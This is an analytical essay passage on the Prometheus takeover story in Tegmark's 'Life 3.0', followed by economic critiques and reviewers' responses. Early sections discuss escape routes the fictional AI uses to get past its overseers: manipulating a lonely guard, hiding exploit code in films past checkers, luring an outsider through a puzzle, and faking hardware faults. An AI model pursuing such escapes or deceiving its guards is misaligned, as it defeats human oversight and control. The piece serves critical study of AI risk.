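Tegmark uses Steve to show how loneliness could lead a guard to break a rule he understands. No single request seems very dangerous to Steve, and each one makes the next harder to refuse. He is also alone, and a colleague might have noticed that something was wrong. The experiments on political persuasion offer only limited support for this part of the story, because getting a trained guard to break a rule is harder than shifting an opinion. But Prometheus can choose whom to approach and needs only one person to give in.

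In another version, Prometheus hides something in one of its films that acts on customers' machines and uses them to free Prometheus. This plot depends on the volume of output. If the checkers caught 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous files and Prometheus tampered with 1,000 episodes, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would get through. This overstates its chances of escape, because the checkers would almost certainly catch the first attempt, and the Omegas might then switch Prometheus off. It would do better to wait for a method it was nearly sure they would miss, and Tegmark does have it wait until the team has relaxed.

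The third story is about Fred, an outsider whose friends tease him for seeing patterns everywhere. He notices a hidden message in the closing credits of a film and follows it to a puzzle with prizes. The instructions include a request not to tell anyone, because the big prize will go to the first person to solve the whole puzzle. He spends hours on an enjoyable game and wins more than $10,000 in bitcoin. While he plays, his computer helps to free Prometheus, which then keeps him busy for weeks with more games and prizes. Prometheus also replaces the film on the site with a version that has no clues.

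Fred has never heard of Prometheus, so the Omegas can't train him or make him follow their rules. The plan also avoids the main risk of tampering with films, because Prometheus loses nothing if nobody notices a clue and can release more obvious ones until somebody in its huge audience responds. Even an Omega who spotted a clue might not be alarmed, because a puzzle hidden in a film looks like a marketing stunt.

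### Why stricter rules would not settle it

The Omegas could make some of this much harder. Tegmark suggests requiring two people at the terminal, recording everything that happens there, and permanently disabling every form of communication except typing. Prometheus could not then have shown Steve his wife on the screen, and Steve would not have been alone at the terminal.

Tegmark thinks a "fundamental instability" would remain, because Prometheus is superhumanly persuasive and can offer people so much of what they want. It promises Steve that it can give his wife a new biological body. It could make offers like this to several guards at once, so a second person at the terminal might join the plot instead of reporting it. Prometheus could also fake a hardware fault so that the Omegas would remove some of its parts for testing. Or the Omegas could become so confident in its goals that they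 released it on purpose.

Tegmark's last reason is that people can't guard against the best escape plans because they can't imagine them. This is plausible for a machine that understands computers, and perhaps even physics, better than anyone alive. But the argument applies equally to every defence, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. A Prometheus that could send out only short typed answers would have fewer ways to escape than one that released films every day, however clever it was. Stricter rules could therefore delay an escape, even if the Omegas could never be sure for how long.

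### What Prometheus does next

Outside the server room, Prometheus has no money, no supercomputer and no human helpers. It prepared for this before leaving by writing software that can gradually rebuild its whole mind. At first it runs on hacked computers around the world. Tegmark says it could steal money with other people's credit cards but has no need to, because it can earn an "honest living" on MTurk. "Honest" is a generous word here, since the business runs on stolen computing power and presumably uses false names.

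Prometheus makes its first million dollars in a day and moves into a rented cloud-computing centre. As with the Omegas, the market was probably too small for earnings that high. At a more realistic $100,000 a day, Prometheus would need ten days, assuming its hacked computers cost nothing. It might also have to compete with the Omegas' own programs for the same tasks.

Prometheus then sells the computer games that the Omegas had been afraid to release. The games bring in $250 million in the first week and $10 billion "before long". They also give Prometheus access to a large share of the world's computers, because each game secretly uses a fifth of the player's processing power for Prometheus's own work. Tegmark puts the number of gamers in 2017 at a couple of billion. If one in a hundred played these games, Prometheus would have the equivalent of about four million computers whenever they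 were all playing. Some players might investigate, though, because many gamers care about how smoothly their machines run.

The Omegas would be even more likely to notice. If an unknown company suddenly matched the sales they had predicted for their own games, they would have reason to check their server room. Warning the world would require admitting what they had built, so they might hesitate. In Fred's story, Tegmark says nobody discovers the escape until it is too late to matter, but he doesn't explain how the Omegas could miss it.

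Prometheus also starts hiring people at once, especially spokespeople for its companies. The recruits believe they have joined large organisations, but Prometheus simulates almost everyone they meet in video interviews and board meetings. It needs far fewer lawyers than the Omegas did because it writes nearly all the legal documents itself. It fills the internet with its articles, comments, product reviews and research papers until it dominates public discussion.

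Finally, Prometheus builds robots that can make almost everything more cheaply than people can. Some of its factories run on nuclear power in uranium mines that nobody knows about. Tegmark says that if even the most stubborn sceptics had known about the factories, they would have agreed by then that Prometheus was unstoppable. The last sceptics change their minds only when robots begin to settle the solar system.

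Tegmark moves quickly from money to robots. Human workers in existing factories would have to make the first robots before robots could build more. Prometheus would also have to get heavy equipment into its mines without the suppliers, drivers or local authorities asking what it was for. Even without the Omegas' safety checks, this early work could take months or years, during which people could still find Prometheus and shut it down.

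| | Opening version | Escape version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assets | A secret server room, shell companies and thousands of MTurk accounts | No money; hacked computers and software prepared before the escape |
| Products | Online tasks, films, news and inventions that people can understand | Online tasks and games, then almost every kind of product |
| Helpers | The Omegas and employees who don't know about Prometheus | Employees who mostly meet simulated colleagues, then robots |
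| Speed | Many years to take over | Much faster, though Tegmark gives no total |
| What limits growth | Fear of a breakout and the speed at which people learn, build and check | At first, markets and human builders; later, how fast robots can build |
| Who decides | The Omegas, on Prometheus's advice | Prometheus |

Even in the opening version, Prometheus does the planning and the Omegas mostly use their authority to refuse things, so an ordinary person might find it hard to tell which version they were living in. In both, they would work for companies with secret owners and get much of their news and entertainment from a machine. But as long as the Omegas control the server room, they can stop Prometheus if they dislike what it is doing, provided they notice the problem and are willing to give up the source of all their wealth and power.

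## Does the argument about economic power hold?

Whether the Omegas or Prometheus end up in charge, they get most of their power by earning money and spending it. Tegmark presents this as a plot and never sets it out as an argument, but the plot depends on five premises:

1. The AI does valuable work at almost no cost.
2. Nobody else has a comparable AI.
3. Whoever directs the AI can quickly reinvest the profits at a high return.
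4. Money buys labour, media and influence over the law.
5. People cooperate because they gain from it.

Conclusion: people who control such an AI, or the AI itself, can buy control of the world without robot soldiers or any other force.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A ruler may value his own position more than anything the Omegas can offer him. Tegmark seems to recognise this, since in his story coups and uprisings remove the last dictators after payments fail. The premises support the weaker conclusion that an AI's owner could buy enough of the world to leave only a few opponents.

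The premises also depend on each other. The Omegas earn high returns only while nobody else has a comparable AI, and they need those returns to pay for the wages, news channels and community projects that win people over. Most of the argument therefore fails if they lose their monopoly.

### What competition would do to the profits

Tegmark accepts that the Omegas made money so quickly only because they had a monopoly on the technology. In chapter 4, under "Slow Takeoff and Multipolar Scenarios", he supposes that other companies also have software that can do MTurk tasks. Supply and demand would then push prices down to "almost nothing", and no company would earn the windfall that gave the Omegas their start. He says the same of their other ways of making quick money, and adds that in a competitive market it is hard to double your money even once a year.

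A moderate price cut would be enough to slow the Omegas down. They spend a dollar on computing, and eight hours later customers pay them two dollars for the results, a return of 100 per cent. Suppose a rival with equally good software and the same costs offers the work for $1.50. The Omegas have to match this, and their return falls to 50 per cent. Both companies still make a profit, so either can cut the price again. If it reaches $1.05, the return is 5 per cent. For a return of r in each eight-hour cycle, the time needed to double a sum of money is:

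doubling time = 8 hours × ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

When r is 1, this gives 8 hours. When r is 0.05, it gives about 114 hours, or nearly five days.

| Price of work that costs $1 to do | Return every eight hours | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 100% | 8 hours | 3.3 days |
| $1.20 | 20% | 30 hours | 13 days |
| $1.05 | 5% | 4.7 days | 47 days |
| $1.01 | 1% | 23 days | 231 days |
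| $1.00 | 0% | Never | Never |

Lowering the price from $2.00 to $1.05 cuts the Omegas' revenue by less than half but makes their money grow fourteen times more slowly. Even then, they earn 5 per cent every eight hours. This is an extraordinary return compared with the 9 per cent a year that pleases the ordinary investor in the story, who needs about eight years to double his money. More companies would therefore enter the market and push the price lower still.

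None of this depends on how clever the AI is. If two companies have equally clever AIs, their customers get most of the benefit. Films are a partial exception, because someone who loves one series won't switch to another because it is cheaper. But rival studios with similar AIs would compete for the same viewers' time, and they could also buy news channels and sponsor candidates.

### Hanson's objection

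The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* Tegmark discusses in chapter 4, thinks the Omegas' monopoly is unlikely. He explains why in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a 2017 review on Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.

Hanson begins by noting that the story assumes a small team that seems harmless to everyone else somehow knows how to start an AI improving itself. The story also assumes that the AI surpasses people at programming AI systems within five hours and goes on to take over the world, while no other team comes close to doing the same.

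According to Hanson, Tegmark must believe in a simple, general design for AI that nobody has found yet. A computer with this design could quickly become more intelligent in some abstract sense, without first getting better at most particular tasks. It could then learn any task it chose with only modest amounts of data and hardware. Hanson attributes the same belief to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI.

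He thinks people learn quite differently from Prometheus, which first becomes good at thinking in general and then picks up particular skills. Students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at using them elsewhere. Even when they are motivated to do well, they struggle with an exam question that differs slightly from one in a lecture a month earlier.

Hanson also has historical reasons for doubt. Technology has mostly improved gradually, and teams have usually had only modest leads over each other. Tegmark himself writes that he has seen fairly steady progress in AI. The closest precedent Hanson can suggest for a sudden general improvement is when humans first became able to talk, reason and copy each other's behaviour. Even these abilities didn't appear suddenly, and humans then took roughly a million years to take over the planet.

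Hanson then looks through the book for reasons to expect AI to be so different, and is "underwhelmed" by those he finds. They are Tegmark's suspicion that there are simpler ways to build a human-level mind than the one evolution found, a historical trend towards cooperation over larger distances, and an intuition that several superintelligences would not stay in balance for long. Tegmark also argues that a team whose AI improved fast enough could stay ahead of everyone, but Hanson replies that this is little evidence of how likely any team is to find such an AI.

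This reply is Hanson's best point. Even if every business decision in the story were realistic, readers would still not know whether anyone will ever be in the Omegas' position. But Tegmark claims only that nobody can yet rule out a fast takeoff, while Hanson wants a reason to think it likely before people spend much effort preparing for it. Someone who thinks the possible harm is large enough could reasonably prepare for a fast takeoff even if it is unlikely.

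Hanson is also unfair to the story when he says that Prometheus learns its skills without vast amounts of hardware. Tegmark says in chapter 4 that the Omegas used vast amounts of it to make up for poor software. Hanson's point about data is stronger, since Prometheus has a copy of much of the web but apparently no large record of people doing MTurk tasks.

Later developments partly support both Tegmark and Hanson. AI companies have found a fairly general method, training one large model on an enormous amount of text and then on many kinds of task. The resulting models can do a wide range of jobs, including many nobody specifically built them for. This is closer to what Tegmark expected than Hanson's comparison with students would suggest. But the method requires enormous amounts of data and hardware, and many companies use it at once, which fits Hanson's view of history.

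### How believers in a fast takeoff can reply

Steady progress can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. In Tegmark's example, an AI at first costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work, and people gradually reduce the cost by factors of ten to $1. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 programmers at $100 an hour each, or $100,000 an hour in total. When the AI costs $1,000 an hour, the same budget would buy only a tenth as much work from the AI as from the programmers. At $100, it would buy the same amount. At $10, it would buy the work of 10,000 programmers, and at $1, the work of 100,000. Each reduction was tenfold, but only the last two helped the laboratory, and together they made its workforce a hundred times larger. It could then use that workforce to reduce the cost further.

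Hanson's history of gradual progress therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change. But crossing the threshold first would not be enough to give one team a monopoly, because its rivals would cross it soon afterwards. If the cost falls tenfold every two years, a laboratory four months behind pays about $15 when the leader pays $10, and can still afford the work of about 6,800 programmers.

The leader could pull away only if its AI then improved very quickly. The table shows how much an AI improves in four months at different rates.

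| Time for the AI's ability to double | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | About 170,000 times |

These multiples are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how to measure ability on such a scale, and an AI that is 16 times better by some measure may not earn 16 times as much. Still, they show why the two sides can expect different futures from the same short leads. People who expect a fast takeoff think a lead of even a few weeks could be decisive once AI does most of the work of improving itself. Hanson doubts that improvement will ever be that fast.

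Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give one reason to expect the leader to get further ahead. People's thinking power stays in their own brains, but a company can copy software perfectly at no cost and run it on all the hardware available. Growiec and Prettner think that even if several very advanced AIs appeared at the same time, small differences between them would probably grow as they improved themselves and gained computing power, until one might dominate the others.

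The same paper gives reason to doubt that anyone could turn this advantage into wealth as quickly as the Omegas do. Growiec and Prettner expect that once machines had replaced people in every essential task, output would grow about as fast as computing power accumulates. That might be 20 to 30 per cent a year, which would double output every 2.6 to 3.8 years. This is about ten times as fast as the world economy has grown in the past, but the revenue of the Omegas' film site doubles about every 18 days.

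A single company can grow much faster than the economy by taking customers from others, but not for long. If the film site kept doubling its revenue every 18 days after reaching $100 million a day, its annualized revenue would match the world's annual output in less than seven months. Reinvesting profits at a very high return is therefore plausible for a small business with a better product, but it becomes harder as the business grows.

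### How long leads last

Since 2023, AI companies have competed closely enough to test the premise of a monopoly, at least for current AI. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

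Seven weeks after the Omegas start Prometheus, their film site would be taking in roughly $16 million a day, if its revenue grew at a steady rate between the figures Tegmark gives. This is plenty of money for a small team, but the Omegas would not yet own any news channels. They begin serious political persuasion only about two years after the launch. Under present conditions, rivals would catch up long before then.

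Counting changes of lead exaggerates the competition somewhat, because the count includes one OpenAI model replacing another. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its finding about GPT-4, OpenAI stayed ahead for much longer than any one of its models did. Its models held first place from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

But having the best model does not by itself give a company a monopoly. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's best model 161.3, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Seven other developers had released models that year that scored about 149 to 155. A customer who found the leading models too expensive could have chosen from several others about as good as GPT-5, which had led the index with a score of 150 in August 2025.

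Some of these alternatives are open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the models work, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. Its earlier estimate was three months. The June issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Open-weight models might lag further behind in actual work, since developers can tune a model to do well on public tests.

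The Omegas could earn roughly $5 billion from their films in four months. After that, anyone could make similar films by downloading a free model and paying for the computing. A secret project would not publish its own weights, but it could not stop others from publishing models that did the same work.

Rankings also miss models that companies keep to themselves. The July issue of the Epoch AI newsletter describes how Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software faults before releasing it to the public. In June, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious faults, more than three and a half times the highest monthly number before the model's release. A company can therefore have a useful ability that most of its competitors and customers lack. But Anthropic announced what the model could do, so everyone else knew what to aim for. The Omegas avoid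 this by saying nothing, and a ranking of public models would not include Prometheus.

### Making the money in public

The Omegas work hard to hide Prometheus, but a company can now earn more than their film site by selling AI openly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion, based on scaling its current rate of regular sales up to a full year. This is about $178 million a day, compared with just over $100 million a day for the film site after three months.

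Anthropic's sales support the premise that AI can do valuable work, but not the premise that the work costs almost nothing. An AI company spends large sums on computing, so revenue of $178 million a day is very different from the same amount in profit. The Omegas' production costs are close to zero, which leaves nearly all of their revenue for news channels, laboratories and politics.

Anthropic also earned this money while rivals sold similar models, so prices cannot have fallen to almost nothing as Tegmark expected they would. One likely reason is a shortage of computers. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply it. If customers want more than all the companies can produce, no company has to sell at cost.

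A shortage could also raise the Omegas' costs, because they rent cloud computers from Amazon for their MTurk work and owners of scarce computers can charge more. If computing that used to cost the Omegas $1 now costs $1.50, while customers still pay $2 for the work, the return on each cycle falls from 100 per cent to 33 per cent. The time they need to double their money then rises from 8 hours to 19. Competition for computers could therefore slow the Omegas even if nobody else had an AI like theirs.

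Prices may also fall later than Tegmark supposed. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used the open model DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work after its release in January 2025. By August 2026, they thought that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the tasks, including programming, that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. If customers switch to such models, Anthropic will have to charge less or stay far enough ahead to justify its prices.

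Selling openly shows rivals what customers will pay for. But it also brings in customers and investors whom a secret company could not approach, and it removes the need for the fake studios and invented employees that could expose the Omegas. An ambitious team today might do better to hide its political aims and sell its AI in public. It would still have to deal with the governments and competitors that the Omegas hope to avoid, and Anthropic's revenue has not given the company control over either.

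### When a superintelligence would pay for what it wants

People who work for the Omegas' companies get wages, and those who accept the Alliance's help get schools and clinics. Whether this would continue depends on what the Omegas or Prometheus would gain by taking things without paying.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, examines this with a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc, which people own and which it can either buy or steal. Thompson then progressively weakens people's position.

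At first, people can still punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. They will punish a theft if doing so leaves them better off than accepting it. The AI expects this, so it buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can move their production to a rival's territory. The AI no longer pays for zinc. But if it takes everything, people will leave, so it may take only part. Thompson calls this skimming. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything once, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and s what it gets in each later period after people have left. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on zinc in the next period compared with zinc now. It skims if:

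δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose stealing everything yields 100 tonnes now and 10 tonnes in each later period, while skimming yields 40 tonnes every period. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI skims if it values next period's zinc at least two-thirds as much as today's, and steals everything if it is more impatient than that.

If the AI has no rivals, people can't leave, but they have little reason to produce zinc that it will take. The same formula applies, and a patient AI taxes people instead of ruining them. It might even commit to a fixed tax, because people who know they can keep the rest will produce more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software can last indefinitely.

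In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then limit production to what they need for themselves and refuse to make more unless the AI pays in advance. The AI pays if it is patient enough to wait for the zinc, and otherwise leaves them alone. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI cares too little about the future.

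Thompson's first case supports Tegmark's premise about cooperation. For years, a government could raid the Omegas' server room, so they have good reason to pay for what they want. But in Thompson's model, a dominant AI with a long future stops paying once people can no longer punish it. Even if the Omegas bought their way to power, they might not keep paying once that power was secure. They might cut back the Alliance's services to a level just good enough to keep people productive.

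Tegmark makes a related point using the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody would gain by changing only their own strategy. If a government gives its citizens too little in return for obeying it, they may decide to overthrow it. Under the Omegas, though, citizens lose much of this bargaining power once robots do most of the work.

This is also the main weakness in Thompson's case for optimism, since his AI spares people because their output is useful to it. He argues that even an AI that was better at everything might leave dull work to people and use its own computing power for harder problems. But a machine like Prometheus could build simple robots for the dull work. Suppose a miner produces $20 worth of zinc a day, while robots could produce $50 worth with the land and energy needed to support him. A patient AI whose only goal was zinc would gain by replacing the miner. Thompson's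 protections therefore apply best while Prometheus still needs people, before it has built its robot factories.

### Giving control away

Competition would reduce the Omegas' profits, but it might also help AI gain control in a different way. Growiec and Prettner argue that people have ordinary economic reasons to hand decisions to AI, such as lower costs, higher productivity and a larger share of the market. A company that wanted its managers to keep making decisions might have to hand those decisions to AI when its competitors did.

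For example, suppose each improvement to a production process cuts costs by 1 per cent. One company's managers approve one AI proposal a week, and its costs fall by 41 per cent in a year. Another company lets its AI carry out a proposal every day, and its costs fall by 97 per cent. Real companies would run out of such improvements, but the careful company would still be under great pressure to stop checking its AI's proposals. Growiec and Prettner apply the same reasoning to whole economies, where slow human decisions would hold back growth. They note that the pressure may be strongest in the military.

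This supports the premise that people cooperate because they benefit, but it makes a monopoly unnecessary. In Tegmark's story, one team becomes rich enough to buy influence over everyone else. In this alternative, many companies and governments each give up some control because refusing would put them at a disadvantage. Nobody has to plan the result or keep a secret, and the AI doesn't have to escape. A rival team that checked less of its AI's output could even overtake the Omegas.

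The case for this outcome is plausible but incomplete. Growiec and Prettner argue for it in words, but their mathematical model begins only after AI has taken over. Governments could require human approval for certain decisions, so that a careful company would not lose business to a careless one. Growiec and Prettner doubt that such restraint could last, because someone would always be tempted by the unused gains. International competition strengthens this worry, since a country that required human approval could still lose business to one that didn't.

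Growiec and Prettner treat losing control and coming to harm as separate steps. They let p₁ be the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a given period, and p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. A further probability, p₃, is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. Finally, p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them later when they turn out to be wrong. The probability of human extinction or permanent loss of power is then:

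p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four probabilities is one-half, the chance of a takeover is 25 per cent and the chance of disaster about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of the separate probabilities. The argument about economic power mainly concerns p₂, whether power is gained through one owner's purchases or through many people leaving decisions to AI. It gives no reason to think that whoever ends up in control will treat people well.

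## How reviewers, readers and researchers received the story

*Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the New York Times bestseller list, and Barack Obama included it in his "best of 2018" list, but several reviewers passed over its opening story. The science journalist Dan Falk never mentions the Omegas in Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, though he discusses "robojudges", machines that might one day decide court cases. The reviewers for Kirkus and Publishers Weekly, two American magazines that review books before publication, don't mention them either. Hanson's doubts about the Omegas' monopoly remain the most detailed criticism of the plot. Most others who discussed it focused more on who ends up in charge.

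### Whether it could happen

The Kirkus reviewer called the book "expert but often wildly speculative" and thought that many of its scenarios read like science fiction. This is a weak objection to the Omega story, which Tegmark presents as fiction. To make a stronger one, a critic would have to say which step in the story fails. The reviewer is more specific about another part of the book, calling Tegmark's solutions to mass unemployment "a stretch".

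Publishers Weekly made a sharper criticism, writing that Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that controlling such a machine would be almost impossible. The two versions of the story contain the same tension. Confinement holds for years in the prelude, but in chapter 4 Tegmark explains why it would probably fail. His preferred solution is to give the machine good goals before it becomes powerful, so that people don't have to rely on confinement afterwards. This is consistent, but the reviewer has a point, because Tegmark also says that nobody yet knows how to do it.

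Stuart Russell, reviewing the book for Nature in August 2017, wrote that he was unlikely to disagree strongly with its premise that decisions people make now may determine whether life spreads through the universe and flourishes for billions of years. Russell was not a neutral judge, because he had co-written the 2014 newspaper article in which Tegmark first sketched the plot. Rose (2017) wrote in *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for the Wall Street Journal, that the idea of a runaway superintelligence had gained credence over the previous few years, "partly thanks to Mr. Tegmark", though many computer scientists still fiercely opposed it. The review appeared in the same week as the book, so Rose must have been crediting Tegmark's earlier campaigning and not the story.

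Leonardo Impett, a scholar who works on computing and art history, gave the most technical reasons for doubt in his 2018 review for New Left Review. He calls the plot "Asimov-esque" and complains that Tegmark passes over the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence. He objects in particular to how Tegmark uses Alan Turing's argument that any computer able to perform a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other, given unlimited time and memory. Tegmark concludes from this that computation doesn't depend on what the computer is made of, and that intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection. Impett replies that these claims are unrelated. He says no AI researcher disputes Turing's result, but many would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, without touching anything in it.

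Impett's description fits Prometheus's education almost exactly. Since 2018, events have mostly supported Tegmark on work done on a screen, because language models have learned to write, program and persuade largely from stored text and pictures. The story requires little beyond these abilities until the Omegas turn to inventions. Prometheus then sends the engineers reports describing new physical effects, which it has somehow worked out from old documents without doing any experiments. The engineers test the ideas but seem to find very few mistakes. Impett's doubt is much stronger for these inventions than for cartoons or transcription.

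Impett also compares Tegmark's case for taking superintelligence seriously to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal reward outweighs any cost. A problem with the wager is that it works equally well for any absurd possibility with a large enough reward attached. Tegmark claims only that nobody has shown the chance of superintelligence to be very small, so the comparison is less damaging than it would be if he relied on a one-in-a-billion chance. People often prepare for dangers that haven't been shown to be very unlikely. A town may build a wall against a flood it expects once in a century, for example, though it can base that estimate on records of past floods, whereas Tegmark relies on a story and some general arguments.

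### Who would be in charge

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, reviewed *Life 3.0* for the Guardian in September 2017. He argued that a technology doesn't determine what kind of society people build with it, since trains, electricity and radio served both dictatorships and democracies. He therefore saw the choice of how to use AI as political and did not want to leave it to Silicon Valley. Few politicians or voters had any opinion about AI at the time, and Harari praised Tegmark for laying out the possibilities for the public.

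He thought the map neglected what happens when AI combines with biotechnology. Long before superintelligence exists, he argued, fairly crude AI will be able to predict people's feelings, make choices for them and manipulate their desires. Elections and markets are based on the assumption that people's choices are their own. If a company can get people to choose what it wants, they may keep voting and shopping as before without making the real decisions themselves.

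The Omegas do much of what Harari fears. Their persuasion sequences leave viewers wanting the next video, and voters elect candidates whom Prometheus picked. Harari's argument implies that a team could attempt this without Prometheus, and the experiments on political persuasion partly support this. But Harari expects AI to get its power from knowing each person intimately, and personalising the arguments added very little in those experiments. The models lacked the participants' heart rates and years of private messages, so the experiments did not test the kind of knowledge that worries him most.

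Tegmark's opening version does not use data from people's bodies. The closest he comes is the security bracelet that a tyrannical chief executive forces everyone to wear. A year later, in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Harari imagined a similar bracelet for North Koreans, which would monitor their blood pressure and brain activity as well as what they said and did. The British journalist James Bloodworth (2018) wrote on the website UnHerd that the argument of *Life 3.0* was similar in many ways to that of Harari's *Homo Deus*.

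Impett's political criticism is about who gets to define the danger. He says Tegmark's book contains more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism". He also thinks that popular physicists and wealthy industrialists had a large part in the AI safety movement, and that it would be a mistake to believe it arose among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. This seems to imply that such people will naturally look for danger in a future machine and pay less attention to companies that already make money from AI.

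The prelude is a partial answer to Impett, because it is about a company that takes over the world with a machine that obeys it. But ordinary workers have very little part in the story. Tens of thousands of people compete around the clock for tasks on MTurk, and Tegmark never returns to them after the Omegas take as much of this work as they dare. Other workers lose their jobs to robots and accept new ones from the same owners, and nobody forms a union or goes on strike. A political critic could fairly say that Tegmark describes a huge transfer of power from the point of view of the people who receive it.

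John Wyatt, a British doctor who writes on Christian ethics, made a related complaint in 2020. He found the book "relentlessly positive" most of the time and thought it reflected the confidence of the Silicon Valley elite. The Mind Matters contributors, whose objection about Prometheus's motives was discussed earlier, are not sympathetic to the left either, but Mind Matters was just as unimpressed by the resulting world and called it "a bureaucrat's idea of a vastly better place". Although governments in that world have shrunk almost to nothing, the Humanitarian Alliance has some of the least popular features of a bureaucracy, since it employs people on projects that a distant office has ranked by benefit per dollar, and nobody can vote against it.

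The study guide publisher SuperSummary reads the prelude more harshly. It says the humanitarian organisations become "unelected totalitarian lords of the earth" and finds it ironic that they got there by promoting democracy. "Unelected" is right, but "totalitarian" goes too far for the opening version, where the Omegas don't punish people for what they think. Tegmark reserves that word for the variation with the bracelets. The guide is more convincing on the conflict between the good the Omegas do and the individual autonomy they take away. Tegmark describes much of the good but mostly leaves readers to notice the loss of autonomy themselves.

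### A way into the subject

Some readers valued the book as an introduction. Haym Hirsh, a computer scientist writing in *Science*, called it highly readable and thought it complemented the more detailed treatment in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Falk expected people who knew Bostrom's book to find some of the material familiar, but judged *Life 3.0* much more grounded than Tegmark's previous book, on multiple universes.

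Teachers have used the story by itself. *Reading response*, written by a student for an American university course in spring 2024, says that the story would have seemed just a tale ten years earlier, but that it was now "a little scary" to think how possible an AI like Prometheus might be. The student also objects that the scenario doesn't address the long-term risks of letting a single AI run the world. Tegmark spends much of chapters 4 and 5 on those risks, so the objection shows how the prelude can mislead readers who don't read the rest. The prelude describes a plan that succeeds, and Tegmark leaves nearly all the reasons for alarm until later in the book.

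Tom Johnson, a technical writer near Seattle, read the book with an AI book club. In *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, Johnson (2026) finds it a bit dated but is struck by how old the current arguments are. He thinks Tegmark would write more urgently about practical dangers today, and he considers the book closer to science fiction than others he has read on AI, mainly because of its long passages on black holes and the rearrangement of matter. He is also sceptical about the principles for safe AI that Tegmark's institute helped to draw up at a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. He compares them to United Nations rulings that much of the world ignores, since companies and countries are all trying to outdo each other. The Omegas, by contrast, have no competitors and can choose how careful to be.

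### What readers said they wanted

Tegmark ended the prelude by asking what the Omegas' plan was, and he invited readers to say what they would want instead. The Future of Life Institute ran an online survey to go with the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 participants. Participants said whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should control it, what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into space. They could also choose among the twelve futures Tegmark describes in chapter 5, which range from a libertarian utopia to human extinction.

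In his 2018 talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark summarised what seem to be the same results. He said that most people wanted humanity to build superintelligence, and that they agreed most strongly that people should be ambitious and help life spread into the cosmos. They agreed much less about who or what should be in charge, and some wanted only machines to be. If these answers are any guide, readers had no shared objection to a superintelligence like Prometheus but would have disagreed about whether the Omegas should own it.

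The answers are a poor guide to public opinion, though. Anyone could take the survey, including people who had not read the book, and those who did were presumably much more interested in AI than most. If half the public wanted superintelligence, and those people were three times as likely to take the survey, about 75 per cent of respondents would be in favour, however many answered. A random sample of 14,866 would be accurate to within about one percentage point, but a larger sample of volunteers only measures the volunteers' views more precisely. Rose thought Tegmark's wish to ask everyone was noble but naive, and complained that the website was full of promotional material for the book.

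The Future of Life Institute later paid for a survey with a better sample, and the answers were much more cautious. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports this national survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted that autumn. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, about 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated approach.

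This doesn't show that people changed their minds after 2017, because the two surveys asked different people different questions, and someone can want superintelligence eventually and still want proof that it is safe. The institute released the 2025 results alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence, so it had an interest in the outcome. In the same announcement, Tegmark said 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not support the existing approach, which could include people with no opinion.

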